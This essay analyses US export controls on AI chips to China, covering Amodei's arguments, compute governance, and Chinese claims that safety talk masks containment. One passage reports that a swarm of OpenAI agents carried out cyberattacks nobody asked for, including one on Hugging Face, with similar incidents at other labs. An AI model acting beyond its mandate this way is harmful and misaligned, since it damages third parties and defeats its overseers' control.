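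Chip controls are more likely to delay a dangerous capability in China than to prevent it. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei guesses that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold each year. If a dangerous capability first takes a million chips, then on that trend it takes 250,000 a year later and about 62,500 the year after. Amodei did not think the controls could stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. By his figures, then, the controls would delay the capability by a little over two years.

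A two-year delay could still help if defenders use the time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws. It reported that the makers of the Firefox browser then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker who got a similar model later would find fewer flaws to exploit. But the delay doesn't apply to an American model that its developer publishes or a thief copies, and biologists may not be able to prepare for a new pathogen as quickly as programmers can repair a browser.

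### Chips that inspectors can count

Some advocates want governments to eventually agree to slow or pause the most dangerous AI development. Each government would then need to know that the others were complying. An inspector cannot see a new training method, but a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide. Amodei made a similar argument about smuggling, writing that a country can hide a billion dollars of economic activity but would struggle to hide ten billion, let alone a hundred.

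Compute governance is the idea of regulating AI through its chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names it as one of two main sources of the present US controls. Alexander describes one version, in which tags on chips let governments track where the chips are and how people use them. He calls this a key technology for monitoring a future international AI pause, and says it would also expose smuggling. Pause AI, a campaign group he quotes, wants a treaty that China also signs, with enforcement strong enough to make signing in China's interest.

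This is a good reason for governments to know where chips are, but a much weaker reason to keep them out of China. The United States could in principle sell China chips that report their location, and would then know more about Chinese AI than it does under an embargo. Chips made by Huawei will not report their location to the United States. That gap is small for now. According to the analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The gap will widen if Chinese factories improve.

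Chip controls can also serve as leverage in negotiations. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of restricting chips to encourage a mutual slowdown. This threat can persuade China only if the United States will hold back once China agrees. Advocates who want the controls to secure a treaty must therefore be willing to trade them away, which those who want to keep powerful AI from Beijing will not want to do.

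### Amodei's January 2025 essay

When Amodei wrote about the controls in January 2025, his main concern was who would hold the most powerful AI. On 6 January, he and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) in The Wall Street Journal. They started from the premise that the United States must lead in AI "to preserve national security", and called for strong export controls to secure a historic advantage for "the free world".

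Later that month DeepSeek released R1, which performed nearly as well as some of the best American models and had apparently cost much less to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 per cent. R1's success at such a low cost suggested that the controls might have failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

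Amodei began by arguing that cheaper training does not reduce the demand for chips. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. If researchers find a method twice as efficient, a company can reach 40 per cent for $5 million. But companies spend the old budget, or a larger one, on a better model, because a more intelligent model is worth so much to them. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most probably in 2026 or 2027.

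Amodei thought American companies would have the chips by then, and that the future depended on whether China did too. If it did, both countries would have such systems, creating a "bipolar world" that he doubted would stay balanced. China could direct more talent and money to military uses and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China could not get the chips, there would be a "unipolar world", at least for a while, in which only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI. They might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep China from getting millions of chips.

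On this view, DeepSeek's success did not show that the controls had failed. The company reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei wrote that the controls were not designed to stop a purchase of that size. Some of the chips were H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Others were H20s, which it could still sell, though Amodei wanted the government to ban them. Any H100s must have been smuggled. He took the mixture as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would have bought only the best chips.

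Amodei did not mention alignment, loss of control or time for safety work anywhere in the essay. He did not explain "existentially", but everything around it concerns the balance of power. In a footnote he said the goal was to prevent China and other authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance", and that he did not want to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine. At the end he cited the Chinese government's human rights violations and its aggressive behaviour abroad.

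Much of this argument matches BIS's own. The concerns about armed forces and human rights appear in the 2022 rule, and the worry about relative military strength appears in the 2023 one. Amodei went further than the agency, whose rules did not mention wanting a unipolar world or a "commanding and long-lasting lead on the global stage". His footnote narrows the aim, but the controls cannot separate military from medical uses, and Amodei did not explain how Chinese patients would get the benefits if Chinese laboratories could not get the chips. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* objected that an American and a Chinese "AI dystopia" are not the only options.

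About a week later Amodei gave ChinaTalk the lead-time argument. It is consistent with the military argument, since both depend on an American lead, but they differ on how to use that lead. Someone concerned with military balance would keep all of it, while someone concerned with alignment would use part of it for safety work, giving up a month of military advantage for every month used. Amodei acknowledged in the interview that it was hard to have both. He also said that he had long wanted to keep the United States ahead and was only now talking about it, so he had not adopted the military argument for the occasion. Anthropic has a commercial interest in weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check his reasoning but does not refute it.

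### Anthropic and Amodei in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei returned to the subject in an essay called *The Adolescence of Technology*. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him as seeing "no reason to give a giant boost to their AI industry" in the years when somebody was likely to build the most powerful systems. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), he also held at that time that slowing AI down was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would continue if democracies stopped.

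Anthropic published its 2028 paper in May. The company wanted the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", and it recommended that they act against chip smuggling and Chinese use of foreign data centres (a route that BIS narrowed that November), and close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It put the threat of AI-enabled repression first, military uses second, and the danger that a close race would discourage caution after both. It supported talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but thought they were most likely to succeed when the United States had a large advantage.

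The paper fits the lead-time argument less well than one might expect. Anthropic did not propose that American companies spend any of the 12 to 24 months on safety, and it asked democracies to adopt AI faster. In its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, but a country that slowed down to be careful would normally see its lead shrink. A country could be careful and still extend its lead if its advantage in compute were as useful as Parrack thinks, but Anthropic did not make that case. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of a newsletter about Chinese AI, accused the company of "unfounded confidence" and of ignoring contrary evidence. The second charge is a little unfair, since Anthropic did answer the objections that controls encourage Chinese chipmaking and more efficient Chinese models. A better criticism is that neither of Anthropic's two scenarios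 involves an American company losing control of its own system after the United States has won a commanding lead.

By September Amodei was taking that possibility much more seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to do much of the work of building its successors and because over the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. He wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

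Amodei still tied the amount of time to the lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports his argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down more, those projects may overtake them, and he feared the projects would then "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" or use AI to dominate democracies militarily. His sentence combines the safety and military reasons. "Carefully preventing" is hard to reconcile with his admission elsewhere in the essay that incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry and at Anthropic.

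Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but in May his company had put the American lead at several months or more. To cover the difference, the United States would have to lengthen its lead, which he wants to do with chip controls, or China would have to slow down as well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) asked for both. He described the last of his three steps as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. He again rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states must not "build AI first".

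Chips were otherwise a minor part of that essay. Amodei listed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. All five would bind American developers, and together they would make companies use their lead to slow down, which neither the chip rules nor Anthropic's May paper had provided for. Under this plan, the chip controls serve only to keep that lead large enough for companies to slow down without being overtaken.

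### Advocates who doubt the controls

Some people who share the fear of catastrophe doubted from the start that the controls would reduce it. A week after the 2022 rule, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022) asked how the rule would affect existential risk. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned with global catastrophic risks discuss their work. The author was unsure whether the rule would set Chinese AI back by years or by decades, and thought it might eventually produce a powerful Chinese industry with no ties to America.

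The author was equally unsure about war. Countries that trade in essential goods have more to lose by fighting, so cutting the trade may make conflict more likely. But if the most dangerous moment comes when a rising power overtakes an established one, a policy that delays that moment may keep the peace for longer. One commenter, aogara, was certain that the controls raised the risk of war, and would rather lose Taiwan than add 0.1 per cent to the chance of nuclear war. Bauschard made a related objection to Amodei in 2026. If Chinese leaders believe that an American company is about to gain a decisive advantage, they may act against Taiwan or the American AI effort before it does. The longer the controls extend the American lead, the more reason Chinese leaders would then have to respond desperately.

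In the replies to poppinfresh, aogara expected the rule to slow Chinese AI by a few years and counted that as a benefit. But he also thought it would reduce American influence, because the United States could not make China accept safety standards in return for chips it no longer bought. He could not say which effect was larger, and suggested that people who expect advanced AI to take longer should give more weight to influence. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had taught Chinese students online, thought Beijing would take the controls as a sign that AI was central to future power and that an arms race had begun. He thought they would probably lead China to double down on its AI plan for 2030 and invest even more in research.

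Miller's objection is awkward for advocates who argue in public that a lead in AI will decide the global balance of power. Alexander believes that Chinese leaders do not expect superintelligence, since otherwise they would be less relaxed about being one or two years behind. If he is right, they have little reason to panic over the controls for now, but an American essay arguing that whoever has the chips will dominate a unipolar world gives them a reason to.

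Another commenter on poppinfresh's post, ofer, questioned whether it would help for American companies to develop advanced AI first. Aogara had written that China "more or less does not care" about existential risk from AI, and ofer asked for evidence that the American government cared more or was better able to regulate its companies. He quoted the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's 2019 principles, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for avoiding a "malicious AI race". Aogara conceded that the answer was unclear but still preferred American companies, because OpenAI and DeepMind had said they were worried about existential risk and had invested in reducing it. Amodei has since cited OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so a stated concern for safety was evidently not enough.

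A commenter called Sharmake went further, arguing that whether the United States or China builds advanced AI matters less than whether anyone can align it. Thomas Kwa replied that the developers' nationality does matter for alignment, because some developers may be more careful or competent than others. The number of competitors and the risk of conflict also matter, he wrote, but these effects push in opposite directions, and he did not claim to know their net effect. Bauschard also sees control of AI as a problem for Amodei's September essay, which describes AI as something that may escape human control in one passage and as a government's obedient weapon in another.

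## The Chinese case that safety language serves containment

In his essays and interviews, Amodei defends the chip controls both as a way to buy time for safety and as a way to stop China gaining military dominance. In the preambles to the rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites weapons and surveillance. A Chinese official who reads all this might conclude that Americans chose the policy first and have been supplying reasons for it ever since. This is the pretext argument, the claim that a policy's stated reason is not its real motive. Chinese ministries, newspapers and scholars have made versions of it, only some of which concern AI safety.

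### How the argument runs

The argument starts with the reasons BIS gave for the 2022 controls, which were nuclear weapons, missiles, military planning and surveillance. Yet the controls block chip sales to a Chinese maker of translation software as well as to a weapons laboratory. Many Western defenders of the controls then give a different reason, such as time for alignment research. According to this argument, if the reasons can change while the policy stays the same, none of them can be the policy's real basis. China gets fewer chips whichever reason is given, so holding China back must be the aim.

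Some American critics agree that the controls reach too far into civilian industry. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, accepts that the government should keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". The Biden administration used the phrase "small yard, high fence" to mean guarding a few technologies very strictly. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* describes how controls on a narrow set of technologies gradually spread to large parts of the chip and computing industry. Someone can accept these criticisms without thinking that Washington lied about its reasons. ITIF's complaint was that the policy would harm America's own security and economy, which an honest but badly designed policy can do.

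Safety advocates have supplied evidence that Chinese critics could cite for the claim that the reasons are interchangeable. Anthropic began its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a letter to the Commerce Department, by calling the January 2025 rule "essential to winning strategic competition with China". It wanted any changes to make the rule better at limiting Chinese access to advanced computing. A few months earlier, 404 Media had summed up Amodei's position as a preference for living under all-powerful AI owned by Americans rather than by Chinese.

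The weak point in this argument is the inference that several reasons imply a hidden one. BIS has kept citing military and surveillance uses for its controls on China, while other people have talked about alignment. If BIS had instead switched to alignment whenever somebody refuted its military reason, that would be good evidence of a pretext. A council that lowers a speed limit to protect children is not hiding a concern about noise just because some residents wanted the lower limit for that reason. Amodei is closer to the suspicious case, since he gave the military reason and the lead-time argument within about a week of each other, but he gave both in public and could believe both.

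The controls would serve every one of these reasons by keeping large numbers of chips out of China, so all their defenders will want that effect whatever their motives. A critic who wants to show that defenders value the effect for its own sake therefore has to find a case where it no longer serves the stated reason. For example, Washington might restrict a Chinese product that has no military use, or tolerate in another country the same risk it cites against China.

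### The ministries and Global Times

China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries usually complain that Washington "overstretches" the concept of national security. This charge of pan-securitisation is milder than it sounds, because a government can overstretch the concept sincerely.

The Commerce Ministry's objection to the January 2025 rule was of this general kind. Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips ‘anywhere’ breaks its export controls* (2025) reports that the ministry firmly opposed the restrictions. A ministry spokesperson said they tightened controls on chips and model parameters, extended American jurisdiction abroad, and interfered with third parties' normal trade with China. These complaints are about the rule's reach rather than the motives of American officials, and in that account the spokesperson did not mention AI safety. The emphasis on third parties made sense, because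 BIS had left its existing chip restrictions on China unchanged and put the new limits mostly on other countries.

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it was withdrawing that rule. It also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls, and warned companies about letting American chips train or run Chinese AI models. Li Yong of the China Association of International Trade told Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group, that this was hegemonic thinking and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the application of one country's law to what people do in other countries. He objected to the guidance's legality and effects but did not claim that Washington's stated reason was false.

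According to Global Times's summary, the warning applied to Chinese AI models in general, not only those with military uses. That supports, better than anything in Li's remarks, the claim that the controls reach the whole civilian sector. The guidance on Ascend chips is harder to interpret. BIS probably relied on its foreign direct product rule, so the guidance may have been an attempt to enforce earlier controls. But the guidance would also make it harder for Huawei to sell its chips abroad, whatever the buyer wanted them for.

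Global Times' *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025), an opinion piece published two months earlier, addresses motive directly. The United States had just added 80 companies, more than 50 of them based in China, to its export control list, on the grounds that they had sought know-how in supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes. The piece mentions this reason once and does not try to refute it. It argues instead that whenever China comes close to leading in a field, Washington declares a threat and then suppresses the industry, as it did with electric vehicles and batteries. It sums up Washington's logic as "China must not lead." Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that the United States was in "a state of panic" over Chinese AI.

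This resembles the argument from interchangeable reasons, except that the reasons vary by industry instead of by speaker. But cars are a poor comparison, because keeping Chinese cars out of the United States protects American carmakers from competition, while keeping American chips out of China costs American chipmakers some of their best customers. A government that accepts such a loss presumably wants more than to protect its own companies, though its aim could be either containment or a weaker Chinese military. The article makes only the general charge and names no safety advocates.

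### An institute linked to state security

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research body attached to the Ministry of State Security, also responded to the May 2025 announcement. CICIR (2025) used a play on words to describe American strategy as *kaiyuan* (开源) and *jieliu* (截流). *Kaiyuan* usually means open-source software, but here it meant opening up the source from which American AI spreads abroad. *Jieliu* meant cutting off the flow of Chinese AI. The institute wrote that BIS's three guiding principles were "nominally" about overseas AI chips, but "in reality" the aim of containing China was far more pronounced.

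CICIR's contrast between a nominal and a real purpose suggests a pretext, but BIS had concealed very little. Its own announcement named Huawei and Chinese AI models, which made it clear that the guidance was aimed at China. CICIR was comparing the title of the guidance with its target, not the official reasons with those of safety advocates.

CICIR also argued that the January rule fell because the Trump administration and companies led by Nvidia thought it would burden American business, damage cooperation with allies and push some countries towards China. This explanation did not include the "safety mitigations" for which BIS had wanted time. The institute evidently saw the rule as one of two ways to contain Chinese AI, and believed Washington had dropped it in favour of the other.

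It then predicted that export controls on China under Trump would "only tighten, never loosen". In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy on Nvidia's H200 chip. This one failed forecast counts against the view that containment is the one aim that never changes, though it does not refute the charge of containment itself.

### Scholars on safety under two presidents

*Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai, 2025) contains the best evidence for the pretext argument in a Chinese academic text, though it does not quite make that argument. Lu and Cai, who both work at Tongji University in Shanghai, compare American AI policy under Biden and Trump. They write that Biden combined rules for safe AI with strict controls on chips and models. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on safe AI and put competitive advantage above safety, and Vice President Vance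 told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by worrying too much about safety. But the chip controls continued. Lu and Cai think the American goal changed from staying ahead to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距), so that China could never catch up.

This is a rough test of motive. If the government had kept the controls mainly for AI safety, it would probably have relaxed them once it lost interest in safety. It did not consistently relax them in the period Lu and Cai describe, so safety was probably not the main reason for keeping them. The test cannot show that containment was the main reason, because concern about the Chinese military, the official reason all along, also continued after the change of president.

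As evidence that the controls have grown, Lu and Cai report that by 29 September 2025 the US Entity List had 3,163 entries and a new rule had extended its restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by a listed company. Some of their other claims are less reliable. They credit the Trump administration with tightening the rules on buying American goods in February 2024, when Biden was president. They also date the licence requirement for model weights to March 2025, although BIS had announced it in January and never enforced it.

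Lu and Cai's reading of one relaxation shows how hard the charge of containment can be to test. In April 2025 the United States stopped sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip less powerful than the H200. In July it allowed them again, on condition that Nvidia and the maker of a similar chip pay the government about 15 per cent of the revenue and accept checks on where the chips went. Lu and Cai see this as a relaxation only on the surface, since the sales would take market share from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers while Washington collected money and information. They may be right about the effect. But if both refusing to sell chips and selling them count as containment, it is hard to say what US action would be evidence against the charge.

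Other scholars make the general charge without discussing AI safety. Cai and Wang (2025), in *美国对华科技竞争“战争化”策略* ("The 'warfare' strategy in US technology competition with China"), attribute American policy to panic about losing hegemony. They classify its methods as attrition, denial, punishment and risk, terms taken from military strategy. They also distinguish the logic of the competition, which increasingly stresses national security, from its core, which is monopolising technology and setting standards. This contrasts a surface reason with a deeper one, but the surface reason is security in general rather than AI safety.

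Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University and the senior of the two authors, returned to the subject in an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Its introduction describes a single campaign running from the first Trump administration, which put Huawei on the Entity List, through Biden's "small yard, high fence" to the second Trump administration, which had reportedly considered banning Chinese models altogether. If the campaign is older than the chip controls, the reasons BIS gave for those controls in 2022 cannot explain why it began. This is a reasonable point about Chinese technology as a whole but a weaker one about AI chips, because a government can have one reason for restricting a telephone company and another for restricting processors.

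Zhu and Ling (2025), in *从特朗普 1.0 到特朗普 2.0* ("From Trump 1.0 to Trump 2.0"), likewise write that the United States has tried throughout to suppress China's high technology to keep its own advantage. They treat this motive as settled and focus on whether the policy will last. They doubt that it can continue for long, because American opinion on China is dividing and allies have little incentive to join a coalition against China.

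### Safety "fused" with security

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, addresses the relation between the official reasons and the AI safety reasons more directly. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026), first published in the South China Morning Post that April, responds to American companies' complaints about Chinese distillation of their models. Xiao writes that distillation is a common technique of uncertain legal status, which American companies have also used among themselves. In Xiao's account, a question about efficiency and intellectual property became one of national security when some American policymakers and companies began to argue that distilled models could serve cyberattacks, disinformation or military applications.

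Xiao sees this as part of a wider shift in Washington's main concern from AI safety, by which Xiao means ethical risks and harm from algorithms, towards strategic competition. Talk of safety continues, but it is "increasingly fused with national security considerations". Xiao could draw this contrast easily in English, whereas in Chinese "safety" and "security" would normally both have been *anquan*.

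"Fused" is a more careful word than "pretext". It implies that concern about safety has become difficult to separate from the competition with China, but not that the people who express it are insincere. Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows is a good example, although Xiao does not mention it. Xiao also warns against letting "security narratives" become "tools of exclusion", which comes close to the pretext argument. But that warning is about how security arguments might come to be used, and it concerns distillation, not chips. Xiao's "safety" also does not include alignment or loss of control, the concerns that most distinguish the advocates' reasons from BIS's.

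### The nuclear comparison

*跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Crossing the trap of the nuclear analogy"), by Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University (2025), comes nearest to a scholarly version of the specific argument, because it discusses both a leading safety advocate and the chip controls. The article begins with people who think governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. Its first example is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, who wants to restrict the spread of the most advanced AI because its misuse could be catastrophic. It also cites Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race, and the UN Secretary-General's call for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

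Su and Jia think the comparison between AI and nuclear technology fails because the two spread differently and carry different kinds of risk. Nuclear technology comes from secret, tightly controlled laboratories and has limited uses, while AI depends heavily on open research and is useful almost everywhere. A nuclear regulator knows what the danger is, though perhaps not where it is. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can say in advance what will go wrong, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance" (共同无知). Strict nuclear-style controls would therefore slow useful work and might still miss the real dangers.

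They see BIS's January 2025 rule as a Cold War-style attempt to build a "technology blockade" against a rival bloc with the traditional tools of arms control. They expect it to fail because a blockade encourages the target to make its own substitutes and because DeepSeek publishes its models openly. BIS had made the comparison with arms control easier by listing "unchecked proliferation" among the risks the rule would reduce.

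Su and Jia then distinguish two ways a historical comparison can affect policy. Some people sincerely believe that the past resembles the present and draw lessons from it. Others already know which policy they want and choose a comparison to promote it. Su and Jia write that both are happening with AI. Their example of the second is American hawks, who they say promote the Cold War analogy to mobilise opinion at home and push for a harder line on China. Su and Jia do not accuse Bengio of this.

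Su and Jia's account is more plausible than the pretext argument because it does not assume that everyone who supports the controls shares a hidden purpose. A scientist can honestly fear a catastrophe and recommend controls, and an official who wants to weaken China can quote the scientist. The official's motive has no bearing on whether the scientist is right, but it gives Chinese readers a reason to be suspicious when the scientist's words are used to support an embargo.

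Su and Jia's case against the chip controls themselves is weaker. They list computing power among the things that spread too easily for export controls to stop completely, but advocates of compute governance point out that large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Su and Jia even recommend that regulators focus on the components through which AI spreads rather than on its finished forms, and chips are an obvious candidate.

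About six months later, Amodei gave them a better example than any in their article. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him comparing such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Nuclear weapons have no civilian use, but hospitals and banks can use AI chips. A Chinese reader could fairly object that the comparison leaves out these users, whom the critics say the controls hurt.

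### An explanation that needs no pretext

Qi Haotian of Peking University repeats the general charge in *超越二元论* ("Beyond dualism"), published in the same issue (Qi 2025). He writes that the United States uses export controls, limits on exchanges and pressure on Chinese companies to contain China's AI development. He cites the chip rules of December 2024 and January 2025 as examples of how Washington also makes other countries choose sides. The title of the first press release in his footnote gives the purpose as restricting China's ability to make advanced chips "for military applications", but Qi does not comment on it.

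He mainly studies when countries cooperate on AI and when they compete. He sorts AI applications by how much damage they could do and how easily people can recognise the risk beforehand. When a risk is serious but easy to recognise, even rivals have reason to manage it together, as China and the United States did when their presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. When a risk is serious and hard to recognise, as with AI in military command, each side doubts the other's intentions and ability to manage the danger, so each strengthens its defences and tightens its restrictions on technology.

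On this account, American officials might be honest about their reasons and restrict chips because they are afraid of what they can't see. The effect on a Chinese company would be the same as under deliberate containment, but fear might ease if both sides could recognise the risks more easily, while a settled wish to keep China down would not. Qi does not draw this conclusion about the chip controls, and his use of the word "contain" (遏制) suggests that he might resist it.

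Qi also notes that American government and industry leaders have drawn ideological lines around AI. He cites a speech by Gina Raimondo, who was responsible for export controls as Biden's Commerce Secretary, and a newspaper article by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. In Qi's account, their shared reason is that democracies should set the rules for AI. This differs from both BIS's military reason and the advocates' concern about alignment.

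### September 2026: Amodei becomes the target

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave Chinese critics a much more convenient text to attack because it called for both slowing AI development and keeping China behind. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), which the Russian state outlet filed under Global Times, sets his warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger beside his call for measures to restrict China's development. In the title, "hostile" refers to what Amodei wants to do to China, and "groundless" to whether the danger exists. Neither charge implies that he was hiding anything, and he had explained openly how he thought the restrictions and the slowdown fitted together.

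The official reaction was similar, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), a newsletter article for the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". "Fearmongering" implies that the speaker exaggerates a danger for some purpose, so the ministry came closer to the pretext argument here than it does in its usual complaint about overstretched security. But it was responding to a proposal to slow AI down, and the chip controls were at most part of the background.

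President Trump also rejected the idea, and Lee reports that Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit only China. This seriously weakens the claim that the US government uses AI safety as a cover, since a government would not normally denounce the cover it was using. The accusation makes more sense against Anthropic, which supports the controls and competes with Chinese companies, but a critic still has to explain why the company would also ask for laws that slow its own work.

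Global Times also published almost the opposite complaint that month. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Chinese experts who thought that anxiety about China was distorting Washington's priorities. Trump had compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said that he wanted to keep the American lead. The article objects that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks of AI disappear. On this view, competition with China was crowding out safety. Lu and Cai had made much the same criticism a year earlier. A critic can believe both that Washington neglects safety and that American companies exploit it, but has to be clear about which Americans are doing which.

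Some of the distrust has little to do with the American government. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match his work within six months or a year. He imagines two futures, one of shared abundance, which he calls communism, and one like the video game Cyberpunk 2077, in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He asks readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever, and says he wants the best AI to be open and cheap. Liu fears a private monopoly, as an American programmer might. But a policy that keeps chips from DeepSeek while Anthropic buys as many as it can afford would look to him like a step towards the second future.

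Other Chinese sceptics find the danger hard to believe. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) reports that in Beijing the answer to an AI system out of control could be to unplug it, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible. Someone who thinks the remedy is that easy will naturally wonder why Americans keep talking about loss of control, and an obvious guess is that they want to hold China back. This suspicion arises more because the advocates' reason seems implausible than because it differs from BIS's. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". That concern about sovereignty would be a reason to refuse even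 if Beijing thought Amodei completely sincere. Beijing was not rejecting the whole subject, since it had updated its own framework for AI risks.

None of these Chinese texts makes the full argument, which is that BIS gives military reasons for the controls, advocates give different ones, and the difference reveals a hidden aim of containment. Su and Jia make most of this argument but attribute much of the problem to a bad comparison, and Amodei's critics attack his proposal without comparing it with the preambles. A dozen or so texts are too few to show that nobody in China has made the full argument. They do show that officials and scholars can accuse the United States of containment without making it, and several do so without mentioning AI safety.

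### The American reply about civilian users

The United States answers the charge of overreach by arguing that nobody can reliably separate China's civilian buyers from its military ones. BIS made this argument in 2022, citing China's policy of military-civil fusion. The American armed forces had already discovered how much they depended on the same kind of hardware. *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Project Maven, an early Pentagon effort to adopt AI, found the department's existing computers completely unsuited to the work. In November 2017, General Jack Shanahan described the project's results in a keynote at an Nvidia conference and said that the Pentagon should never again buy a weapons system without AI.

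Even a small leak of chips from civilian buyers to the armed forces might justify a broad control. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Chinese companies would buy a million advanced chips a year and the armed forces need 10,000. Civilian buyers could meet that need by passing on 1 per cent of their chips. To prevent this, inspectors would have to trace more than 99 chips in every 100, in a country whose government has a policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. A US licensing officer who takes the military danger seriously will therefore want to refuse nearly all Chinese buyers.

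Chinese scholars largely accept that AI is dual-use. Lu and Cai write that this blurs the boundary between civilian and military, and Qi describes AI as both a general-purpose and a dual-use technology. But they conclude that the two countries should talk more and agree on limits for the most dangerous applications. So the disagreement is mostly about who should bear the consequences of uncertainty over whether a use is civilian or military. Under the controls, a civilian company in China bears them even if it has never dealt with the armed forces.

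The same arithmetic is also a problem for the American side. Amodei himself says a Chinese company could still get a few tens of thousands of chips. If 10,000 are enough for the Chinese armed forces, they can probably get them, and the controls mainly hold back commercial AI developers who need hundreds of thousands. A defender of the controls can answer that the largest models are themselves useful for weapons and military planning, as BIS argued in 2023. That answer is stronger for a general-purpose model that helps run a war than for nuclear simulation, which was near the centre of BIS's case in 2022.

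Some American supporters of the controls go further than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did. BIS had said only that military and civilian users were hard to tell apart. In a May 2025 comment to the bureau, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wrote that Beijing had put AI to use throughout Chinese society, "all with the aim of strengthening its military prowess and economic potency". If every civilian use of AI in China counts as part of a national effort against the United States, the distinction no longer matters, and the policy requires controls on the whole sector. A Chinese critic would call that containment, and it would fit the usual definition.

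## How far the official and the safety reasons differ

The pretext argument holds only if the official reasons and the safety reasons differ enough for one to look like a cover for the other. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the safety advocates disagree about what makes advanced AI dangerous, but they share several fears.

The table below compares the official and the safety reasons on five points. It leaves out the advocates' wish to keep powerful AI away from authoritarian governments, because Amodei and BIS say much the same thing about it.

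| | BIS's official reasons | Advocates' safety reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | The Chinese state and its armed forces; since January 2025, also terrorists and other malicious users | Highly capable AI systems, people who might misuse them, and developers in too much of a hurry |
| Feared event | China fights, spies or represses more effectively, or somebody uses AI to make a weapon or mount a cyberattack | People lose control of an AI system, or somebody uses one to cause mass harm |
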